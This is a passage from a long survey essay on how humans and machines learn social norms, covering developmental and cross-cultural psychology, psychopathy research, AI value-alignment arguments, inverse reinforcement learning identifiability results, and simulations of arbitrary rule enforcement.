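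Two other findings are harder for nativists to explain. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that most members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things like "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries likewise tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable if they thought it was common. A mechanism dedicated to detecting what a community requires ought to be better at distinguishing that from what people merely tend to do. The second finding is that people outside the laboratory seldom give anything up to punish strangers when no one is watching. An experimenter is always watching in the games, so they may exaggerate how strongly people want to punish for its own sake.

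The protests in the puppet studies can be explained in two ways. Nativists take them to show that a three-year-old grasps a rule. Heyes suggests that the child finds the puppet's unfamiliar action unpleasant and has learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" make others change what they are doing. To test this, she proposes rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If the protests come from general learning, these children should object when the puppet copies the adult. If they come from inferring a rule, the rewards should make little difference. Nobody had run this experiment when she wrote.

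Heyes's critics object that any way of thinking so useful should have become innate over time, because genes that reduced the need to learn it would have spread. Heyes answers with research on fear. People seem to inherit a tendency to notice snakes quickly, but they learn to fear snakes by the same process that would teach them to fear flowers, and they lose the fear at the same rate. So selection seems to have changed what people attend to but not the learning process. Norms could plausibly work the same way, but this is an extrapolation from snakes. Heyes says she is offering a framework for testing the two theories against each other and doesn't claim to have shown that hers is right.

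### How much norm psychology varies

Davies, in *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies*, collects evidence that people in different countries think about norms differently. If everyone inherited the same norm psychology, we might expect them to think about norms in roughly the same way. In a survey covering 50 countries, people imagined riding in a car when a close friend, driving at 35 miles per hour or more in a 20 zone, hit a pedestrian. There were no other witnesses, and the friend's lawyer wanted them to testify that the friend had been driving at 20. More than 90 per cent of people in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse and that the friend had at most some right to expect the favour. In South Korea, Russia and Venezuela, only about a third said this.

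A second study asked people in ten countries to judge someone who took another person's belongings, on purpose or by accident. Americans and Ukrainians judged deliberate theft much more harshly than accidental taking. The difference was smaller in the other eight countries, and people in Fiji, Namibia, Tanzania and New Ireland, an island in Papua New Guinea, judged the two the same.

Henrich, one of the leading nativists, gives a cultural explanation for such differences. He traces the concern for impartiality to the medieval Western Church, which he thinks weakened kinship ties in parts of Europe. Davies notes that Italy complicates this explanation, because the Church certainly influenced Italy, yet only 43 per cent of Italians would refuse to lie for the friend.

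The car survey poses little problem for nativists, because they expect the content of norms to vary, and "don't lie in court for a friend" is content. The theft study is harder for them to explain, because whether someone considers intentions at all seems to be part of how that person thinks about norms, which nativists say is innate. A nativist could reply that "ignore excuses" is just another local norm, about how to judge people. Heyes points out that it isn't clear how much variation, or what kind, would count against either side.

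### What a machine would lack on each view

If the nativists are right, a machine lacks the inborn human sense for when a regularity is a norm, and the inborn mechanism that makes people want to follow the rules they learn. It could still learn the rules by general inference, as people learn chess without a chess instinct, although it might need far more examples than a child does.

On Heyes's view, the genetic gap is smaller. Humans inherit larger capacities for learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards, none of which is specific to norms. Much of the rest comes from what she calls commentary, which is people's statements about what others ought and ought not to do. A language model's training text is full of such statements. But her account of emotions such as guilt also relies on the body. A child who fails to help feels uneasy,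 and the feeling becomes guilt when she uses a rule about helping to explain it. A system with no such feelings could learn the rule but would have no unease to explain with it.

So despite their dispute, both theories allow that a learner without human genes could learn a community's rules. Both also give reasons to doubt that it would automatically acquire the motives that usually come with those rules.

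### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began the research that comes closest to testing whether children know what rules are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his method. An experimenter tells a child about a familiar misdeed, such as pushing another child off a swing or coming to school in pyjamas, and asks whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country, and finally asks why it is wrong.

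By their fourth birthday, most children judge the two kinds of misdeed differently. They say that pushing or hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, usually because it hurts someone. They say that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, and their objections to it concern custom, order or getting into trouble. Like the broken traffic light, the question about the teacher separates the rule from the reason for it. Young children can tell the two apart, at least for rules whose purpose they can see when another child cries.

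Psychologists disagree about what produces this pattern. Shaun Nichols argued that people treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it arouses strong feeling. He asked participants about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, although they objected to it as disgusting rather than harmful. But when Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly, 71 per cent said it had, and those who saw harm were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission. If Nichols is right, a learner without feelings would have trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart, whereas on Royzman's account it would need only to recognise harm.

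### Evidence from psychopathy

People with psychopathy offer a partial natural experiment on this question. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation, antisocial behaviour, and reduced guilt and empathy. People with the disorder grow up among the same norms as everyone else and have roughly the same brain, but they have weaker emotional responses to other people's suffering.

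*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that in 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's task to psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble distinguishing moral from conventional misdeeds, but in an unexpected way. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to deny that *any* misdeed would become acceptable if someone in authority allowed it, so they treated talking in class much like hitting. The usual explanation is that people who don't feel for victims can't see suffering as a special reason against an act, so all rules look alike to them.

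A simpler explanation is that Blair's participants could rate each misdeed separately, and prisoners have good reason to condemn everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) therefore had 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, sort the misdeeds into moral and conventional ones, so that calling everything a moral wrong was no longer a safe answer. The researchers also tested healthy people outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the misdeeds, but some components of psychopathy predicted it, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. The researchers conclude that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

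The study found no overall deficit, but that doesn't prove that psychopathic people understand morality normally, especially since some components of the disorder did matter. The study still removes the best-known reason for thinking that people without the usual feelings can't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

Later studies have tried to separate what psychopathic people know from what they accept or would do. In studies of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, some found no effect of psychopathy, while others found more willingness to make the sacrifice. The results may differ because researchers asked different questions. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gives its main finding in its title. One would expect this pattern if the disorder affected what people are prepared to do more than what they think is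 right.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a more direct comparison, in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. If people with high psychopathy scores differed from others only because they misread society's standards, the scores should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggest that they differ partly because they misread society's standards and partly because their personal standards are different.

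*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas are too abstract to reveal the effects of psychopathy, because people can answer them from general principles without responding to anyone's distress. In samples from the general public, psychopathy did affect some judgements about harming others when the questions concerned harm more directly. One prominent theory attributes this to a failure of learning. Most children find another child's crying unpleasant and learn to avoid whatever caused it, but a child who barely reacts to the crying does not learn to avoid causing it.

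This theory would also explain why knowledge and feeling are hard to separate completely. Someone who never learned from distress can still learn from other people that cruelty is wrong, and can repeat the principle correctly in a test. But she may do worse when no principle she has heard covers the case. A language model, which learns about distress from descriptions, could have the same weakness.

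The comparison with machines has limits. Psychopathic people have reduced feelings rather than none, and have spent years among people who reacted to what they did. They also have human bodies, so they know what physical pain feels like. Distinguishing rules against hitting from rules about pyjamas is an easy test of whether someone understands a norm's purpose. None of these studies tested whether psychopathic people can say what an unfamiliar norm is for, or when its purpose calls for an exception.

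### Learning about people from outside

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably kill everyone, think machines lack something that even psychopathic people have. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with how people wince when a rock falls on someone else's toe. Early humans and their ancestors had to predict one another. Brains are hard to predict, but theirs were much alike, so each person could use her own as a template and imagine being someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that evolution never fully separated this imagining from the imaginer's own feelings, and that this is why people wince. They think kindness grew partly from this accident.

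A machine has no toes and no pain signals, so it can't predict that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to model humans from the outside, as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to become kind in the process, because there are ways to predict people other than imagining oneself in their place. Similarly, a robot arm works without blood, although someone who had seen only living arms might think blood was essential.

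They add that human culture developed as accidentally as human biology. Christian belief in the equality of souls played a part in ending slavery, they argue, and a species with different brains would have responded differently to each event in that history. They therefore reject the suggestion that engineers could raise an AI like a child, since an upbringing has its usual effects only on the kind of brain that human children have.

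Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their account of empathy is a guess and that the real story is probably more complicated. Even if the account is right, it does not show that a machine can't learn what norms are for. They say that the machine must learn about people from scratch, which means that it has more to learn. Their argument mainly gives reason to doubt that the machine would care about people. When a person imagines someone else's pain, she usually feels some of it, so understanding gives her a motive to help. A machine might predict pain perfectly without feeling any of it, and so have no such motive.

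### Values formed within a lifetime

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people want), dispute the emphasis on ancestry. In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), they point out that evolution gives people values only indirectly. It produces a genome, which helps build a brain that learns, and the person comes to care about particular things during her own life. Billions of people have gone through this process, and researchers can study it as it happens.

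In a companion essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner gives a reason to think that people must learn most of their values. A child's concept of death, for example, forms as she learns about the world, and the genome can't specify in advance which of her neurons will end up representing it. It therefore can't contain an instruction to be afraid of death whenever those neurons fire. It can specify simpler things, such as that sweet tastes are rewarding and that pain is not. More complicated values, including concern for friends or for fairness, would have to develop from these simple signals through experience. If so, people who understood the process well enough might be able to produce something like it in a machine.

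This fits well with Heyes's account, in which a Victorian child learns to value standing up through ordinary reward. But it does not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree that upbringing and culture matter and doubt only that they would work on a different kind of mind. In Turner's argument, the genome still determines the simple signals, and a small difference in these may lead to very different values. Psychopathy may be an example. If the theory about distress is right, a weaker reaction to crying is enough to change what someone learns to care about, even with a human brain and an otherwise ordinary childhood.

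The same example gives some support to Turner and Pope, because it replaces a vague worry about ancestry with two questions that researchers can investigate. One is which early signals make other people's suffering matter to a child, and the other is whether training could supply a substitute. Nobody yet knows how many such signals there are. A machine's lack of evolutionary ancestors may matter little if there are only a few, but if there are many, or if they work only in a brain like a human's, engineers may fail to make a machine care about the purposes of norms even if it can explain them correctly.

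## Formal results on inferring purposes from behaviour

Children and machines both have to infer what people want partly from how people behave. Computer scientists and economists have studied how much behaviour can reveal. Their theorems usually assume the observer has unlimited data, so the limits they establish apply to any learner that has only behaviour to go on, whatever its origins.

### From behaviour back to goals

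The standard model describes a person who moves from one situation, or state, to another by choosing actions. Each action brings a reward, a number for how much she values the result. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the average, over everything that might happen, of

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

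where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward that would make it the best one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem, with the hope that it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists discover what a natural system is optimising.

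*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts inferring the reward behind behaviour with imitation learning, in which a program copies the policy without inferring the reward. Copying is enough while circumstances stay the same, but someone who knows the reward can also work out what people would do in new circumstances. For example, economists used the behaviour of Danish car buyers under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars to estimate what the buyers wanted, then predicted the effect of lower taxes, with which Denmark had little experience. The difference between copying the policy and knowing the reward resembles the difference between conforming to a norm and knowing its purpose, if its purpose is what the people following it want.

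### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards would make a given policy the best one. Suppose a person always takes her usual action, and the reward depends only on the state she is in. Let *P*₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her usual action, and *P*ₐ the same table for some alternative. The list of rewards *R*, one for each state, must then satisfy

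(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

for every alternative, where *I* is the identity matrix. The part (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the value of each state if she carries on as usual. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition from the fact that the reward for being in a state is the same whatever she does next. Her usual action is therefore best if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would.

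A constant reward makes any behaviour optimal. If every state gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no action is better than any other. Whatever a person does is therefore consistent with her being indifferent to what happens. To exclude constant rewards, Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards under which the observed behaviour does clearly better than the alternatives, but the programmer supplies this preference rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

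Another reward function that always fits rewards people for doing what they already do. Rawat and Rust write it as log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that someone in state *s* takes action *a*. On this reading, Yasawan women avoid moray eel because they want to avoid it. Rawat and Rust call the estimate trivial, and I agree in the case of car buyers, but it may sometimes be right for norms, since some people do follow a norm for its own sake.

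Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Part of it comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from a state *s* to a state *s*′, where Φ can give each state any number. Over a whole life these additions cancel, apart from −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the person started. Nothing she does can change that amount, so it doesn't affect her choices and can't be inferred from them.

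A second ambiguity matters more for norms. Suppose a certain fish leaves half the people who eat it full and half ill, and an observer has worked out that people value eating it at −5 on average, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. Very different goals can produce that average.

| What people want | Value of being full | Value of being ill | Average while half fall ill | Value once the fish is safe |
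|---|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid illness | +10 | −20 | −5 | +10 |
| To avoid the fish itself | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| To fall ill | −20 | +10 | −5 | −20 |

All three goals predict the same behaviour while the toxin is present, but they diverge, like Kripke's plus and quus, on a case that hasn't come up. If the fish became safe, only people who had been avoiding illness would start eating it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can give that action any value. The result requires that the reward can vary with an action's outcome, as it does in the table.

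According to the same paper, the ambiguity is often harmless if a learner will act only in the environment where it watched people, because all the rewards that fit what it saw lead to the same behaviour. A machine could therefore follow a community's norms well for years with a badly mistaken idea of their purpose, and the mistake would show only when circumstances changed.

Watching people in more than one environment helps an observer infer their purposes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how people turn their goals into actions.

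### Goals and ways of planning

Someone who eats a poisonous fish may want to be ill, or may have made a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits the explanation of behaviour into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and errors. The observer knows the behaviour π completely and has to find a planner and reward for which *p*(*R*) = π.

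Their first theorem is that any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

The more troubling pairs reverse everything. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward as *p* would treat its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

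−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

If *R* is the wish to avoid poison and *p* is ordinary good sense, the reversed pair describes a woman who wants to be poisoned but always picks the action that serves this wish worst. She also avoids toxic fish, and would start eating the fish if it became safe. The two pairs predict the same acts in every environment, so the experiment that separated the goals in the table can't distinguish them.

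Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that contains a pair can generate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some useless pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a planner that always produces the observed behaviour with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

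The pair that people would regard as sensible is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify where and by how much people fall short of their own goals. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of that effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. Their argument about the useless and reversed pairs is more exact, although it assumes a programming language that can briefly express operations such as "take the opposite".

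People nevertheless routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, although they need not concern social norms. People could inherit these assumptions, in which case a machine might lack them.

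Every learning system favours some explanations over others, so a trained network will settle on one. The theorem implies only that the observed behaviour does not determine which. A language model's training text also contains a great many remarks about why people did things. To predict those remarks well, a model has to reproduce the assumptions behind them, wherever people got them. It would then attribute goals much as people do, including where people are wrong.

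### What can break the tie

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of an action, the probability of choosing it is

exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions and β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, someone choosing between two actions picks the one worth 2 more about 88 per cent of the time. For any positive β, this excludes the woman who plans backwards. The approach works well enough for practical use. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

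Under the assumption of noisy rationality, mistakes are informative because they indicate how much a person minds the difference between options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. An observer who knows only that her choices get close to the best ones in the long run can discover her favourite action in each situation, but not how she ranks the rest. If he can also assume noisy rationality, he can estimate the whole reward, and the estimate improves the more often she visits a situation. Well-kept taboos are therefore hard to study this way. Nearly every woman in Yasawa avoids the forbidden fish, so there are few mistakes to learn from.

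People can help by saying which of two sequences of events they prefer, much as they judge an assistant's answers during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in an environment if people's errors follow the noisy-rational pattern exactly. Error-free comparisons reveal less, since they give the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Neither kind determines the reward for events that can't happen there. In a town where every traffic light works, for example, comparisons between real journeys would not show what people want at a light that never changes.

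The assumption about errors matters a great deal, and real people's errors do not follow such a simple pattern. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the usual models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Another approach is to learn how people's goals lead to their behaviour instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that did this using cases with known goals. Someone has to know the goals in those cases, which is reasonable for a robot's chores but harder for an inherited custom.

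Language can also narrow the possible purposes behind behaviour. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, because either alone can be ambiguous. A language model uses the instruction to identify which features of the scene matter, and the demonstration to clarify the instruction when it is too vague. The method worked in simulation and on a real robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook something while demonstrating a task. Its method collects further demonstrations aimed at the neglected feature, and models the person as having the same goal in both sets but paying attention to different things. The robot therefore need not conclude that someone who at first ignores a feature doesn't care about it.

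Speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. A woman who consistently chose what she least wanted could also say the opposite of what she wanted. Instructions help only if people mostly say what they mean, which is a modest assumption when someone is telling a robot where to put a cup. That assumption helps less with old norms, because people can be sincere and still wrong about what a norm is for, like the Yasawan women who said that shark gives babies rough skin.

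Psychologists have proposed that children infer purposes from behaviour by considering a limited range of explanations. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a moral theory as a set of weights on abstract principles for valuing other people's welfare. Some societies regard hiring one's brother as corruption and others as a duty, and the model represents this as a difference in the weight they give to family. The child infers the weights from a few noisy examples and combines evidence from different situations, so an observation about sharing food can inform a judgement about hiring. She can then judge cases involving people she has never met. This is good evidence that structured assumptions can make the problem solvable, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model by simulation and supplied the principles in advance. They also assume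 that all humans share the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare, and a machine would need an equivalent.

Sanctions make purposes even harder to infer, because what one person does depends on what others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) analyses an observer who sees one player respond to another player's fixed strategy. The observer learns how good each response is on average against that strategy, but this may not be enough to predict a good response to a different one. Likewise, if villagers always punish anyone who eats a forbidden fish, watching them will not reveal who would eat it if the punishment stopped.

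### A food ban with two possible purposes

Suppose a community bans a certain food, and an observer is considering two explanations. On the toxin account, people avoid the food because it can poison them. On the loyalty account, they avoid it to show that they belong. The observer starts at 50:50, and Bayes' rule tells him how to update:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | toxin) / P(evidence | loyalty).

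People are likely to obey the ban on an ordinary day whichever account is true. If the probability is 0.95 under both, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds would still be 50:50 after a thousand ordinary days.

Suppose a trader now brings a batch that a laboratory has certified as free of toxin, and that people would eat it with probability 0.9 if the toxin account is right and 0.2 if the loyalty account is right. If they eat it, the odds for the toxin account become 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, and its probability rises to 4.5/5.5, about 0.82. If they refuse, the odds become 0.1/0.8, or 1 to 8, and the probability falls to about 0.11.

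Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. The observer can learn so much from one batch of fish because the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 already assume that people pursue their goals sensibly, and because he never considered the woman who plans backwards.

The figures also assume that people believe the certificate. Rawat and Rust emphasise that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as preferences, and that economists often assume people's beliefs match the facts. If there is instead an even chance that the community distrusts the laboratory, in which case nobody eats the fish, the probability of refusal is 0.55 on the toxin account and 0.9 on the loyalty account. A refusal then lowers the probability of the toxin account only to 0.38. When the goal is obvious, researchers can infer beliefs from behaviour. Professional tennis players want to win, for example, so their choice of serves reveals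 what they believe about their chances. With an inherited taboo, the observer may know neither the goal nor the beliefs.

### Functions that are nobody's goal

Both accounts of the food ban concern what people are trying to do, but the function a practice was selected for may never have been anyone's aim. Suppose that the ban spread because it prevented poisoning, but that people keep it now because respected elders taught it to them. A certificate wouldn't affect that reason, so they would refuse the safe batch, and the observer would put the toxin account at 0.11. He would be right that people are not trying to avoid poison, but anyone who took this to explain why the ban exists would be misled. Something like this could easily happen with the taboos in Yasawa.

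Research on the evolution of rewards gives the point a mathematical form. In AI research an engineer normally supplies the reward, whereas *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces the motivation of animals back to evolution over many generations. In 2009, Singh and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two levels. Fitness, *F*, scores an agent's whole life, while the reward, *R*, guides its learning from moment to moment. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the best reward on this approach as the one with the highest expected fitness across a range of environments:

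*R*\* = the *R* that maximises the average of *F*(life of an agent that learns from *R*).

The reward that best promotes an agent's fitness can differ from fitness itself. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) reports that Singh and colleagues searched through possible rewards and found advantageous ones that did not match the fitness measure. For example, a creature whose fitness depends only on how much it eats, but which cannot eat while thirsty, would probably do better if it found water rewarding in itself. An observer who correctly inferred its reward would conclude that it wants water, but could not tell from that reward that water matters only because it allows the creature to eat.

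The relation between reward and fitness also changes over time. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward as aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness, and describes evolution as slowly bringing the two together. But as other agents learn, the environment changes, so the best reward changes too, with no clear end point. Even a perfect inference about what people want today may therefore reflect past conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a related proposal to treat human biases as rational behaviour for an ancestral environment, because it assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

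### What comparisons between groups would add

To find a selected function, an observer has to study what made the practice spread. The cake-sharing model from the first section suggests how. In that model, the proportional growth rate of each demand's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. An observer who could see only the shares over time could subtract one demand's growth rate from another's, which would cancel the average and leave the difference between their payoffs. This would show how much better one practice did than the other, but not why.

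To find out why communities ban eating certain fish, an observer needs to compare places where the possible explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose that selection against poisoning would leave a ban in 80 per cent of communities with toxic fish and 30 per cent of those without, while a ban that served only to display loyalty would occur in half of communities of either kind. The observer visits four communities that have never had contact. The two with toxic fish have the ban, and the two without don't. The probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 0.31, if the ban was selected against poisoning, and 0.5⁴, about 0.06, if it displays loyalty. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the poisoning explanation is now about 0.83. But if the two communities in each pair were neighbours that had copied each other, each pair would count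 as only one case, and the probability would be about 0.69.

The pattern of bans alone can't distinguish selection from foresight, since people who knew the fish was poisonous would ban it in the same places. If the bans match where the fish is toxic, yet people who trust the certificate still refuse the certified batch, avoiding poison is probably not their own goal. Either selective copying fitted the bans to the fish, or earlier generations understood the danger and passed on only the rule. Records from newly settled islands could help decide between these explanations. People who understood the danger could have banned the fish soon after the first poisonings, whereas selective copying would probably have taken generations.

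## Simulated communities in which agents learn norms from sanctions

Historical records seldom show why a community adopted a norm or how newcomers learned it. In a simulation, researchers choose the norm, decide who enforces it and record everything a newcomer sees, so they can check whether the newcomer learned the right rule. Much of this work uses invented, arbitrary norms, which a language model can't recall from its training text. Real communities have arbitrary norms too, and it isn't obvious why anyone would bother to enforce rules when breaking them does no direct harm.

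### Why a group might enforce pointless rules

Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, the men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season, they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

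Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use this case to distinguish important rules from what they call silly rules. Obeying a speed limit makes other people directly safer, whereas obeying a dress code doesn't directly benefit anyone else, although onlookers may take offence at a breach. Such rules aren't silly to the people who keep them. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. A machine that learned arrow-making by inferring what makes an arrow work might leave the feathers unsmoked, producing arrows that fly well but break the village's norms.

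The paper's explanation is that arbitrary rules show people whether their neighbours enforce rules at all. Belonging to a group is worth more if bystanders will step in when someone cheats you, but serious cheating may be too rare for members to learn whether they will. Rules about dress or manners give them many more chances to see how bystanders behave.

In the model, agents meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as the bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a randomly chosen rule. Some agents are punishers, who always punish a breach, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they are punishers, and the outsider obeys only when the bystander is one. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Obeying or breaking an arbitrary rule doesn't change the victim's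 payoff. Any agent can leave the group and receive nothing from then on.

If a share θ of the agents are punishers, an important rule is worth on average

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

to the victim, before the cost of signalling. With 60 per cent punishers that is 0.2, so belonging pays. With 40 per cent it is −0.2, and an agent would do better to leave. Agents don't know θ, so they count the punishers and non-punishers they meet. An agent with counts of α and β expects the next bystander to be a punisher with probability α/(α + β).

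In a settled group, each agent starts with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, as if it had already met 50 bystanders. Meeting one non-punisher then lowers its estimate of the share who punish from 0.60 to 30/51, or about 0.59. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent a group whose members have lost confidence by starting the counts at 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.60, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3 = 0.40, which makes leaving look attractive even though the group works well. Arbitrary rules help because they supply more observations. If they make up nine in ten interactions, an agent meets about ten bystanders for every interaction involving an important rule, and can correct a misleading first impression before much is at stake.

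The simulations ran 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. When agents lost confidence without good reason that others would punish violations, and signalling reduced their payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of the rules were arbitrary still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40 per cent, groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner, which spared their members further losses.

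In settled groups, where members had little left to learn about each other, arbitrary rules only lowered payoffs. If signalling lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 each time and nine in ten interactions concern arbitrary rules, the punisher loses 0.2 for every interaction that concerns an important one, which cancels the average victim's entire gain.

These results depend on an assumption that the model doesn't test, which is that a punisher punishes every breach. Under this assumption, someone who objects to the wrong feathers would also object to theft. In a real village, the person who scolds others about their clothes may be too frightened to confront a thief, so watching him scold would falsely reassure people that theft will be punished.

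If the link does hold, enforcing the Awá's rule about feathers could help the village even though dark feathers are no better than bright ones. In Merton's terms, the benefit would be a latent function, and any other visible rule that was easy to follow would provide it equally well, including one that required bright feathers. Yasawan women, by contrast, could not replace their taboo on moray eel with a taboo on yams and still be protected. So there may be a good explanation for why the Awá enforce some rule about arrows, but no practical reason why it is this one.

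It can be hard to tell which rules are arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a silly rule as one with no discernible direct effect on welfare, and what people can discern depends on what they know. A visitor who saw Tukanoan women leave manioc to stand for two days might well have classed the wait as silly, like the feathers. They warn that a machine which treats all enforced rules as equally important will make bad choices when it can't follow them all, because people would give up a dress code before a rule that prevents harm. This is good advice, but a machine that misclassified the rules could follow the dress code and skip the two-day wait.

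### Poisonous and harmless berries

Agents in that model know every rule from the start. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put the same idea into a world where agents have to learn almost everything, including how to move. Reinforcement learners see only coloured pixels as they move around a grid collecting berries of 24 colours. A berry normally earns 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each further berry earns it only 1 point. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it is unlikely to work out which one caused the drop.

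People face this problem with slow poisons such as cyanide. Köster and colleagues mention another case from Latin America, where some groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but the cooks generally can't explain the practice except as tradition.

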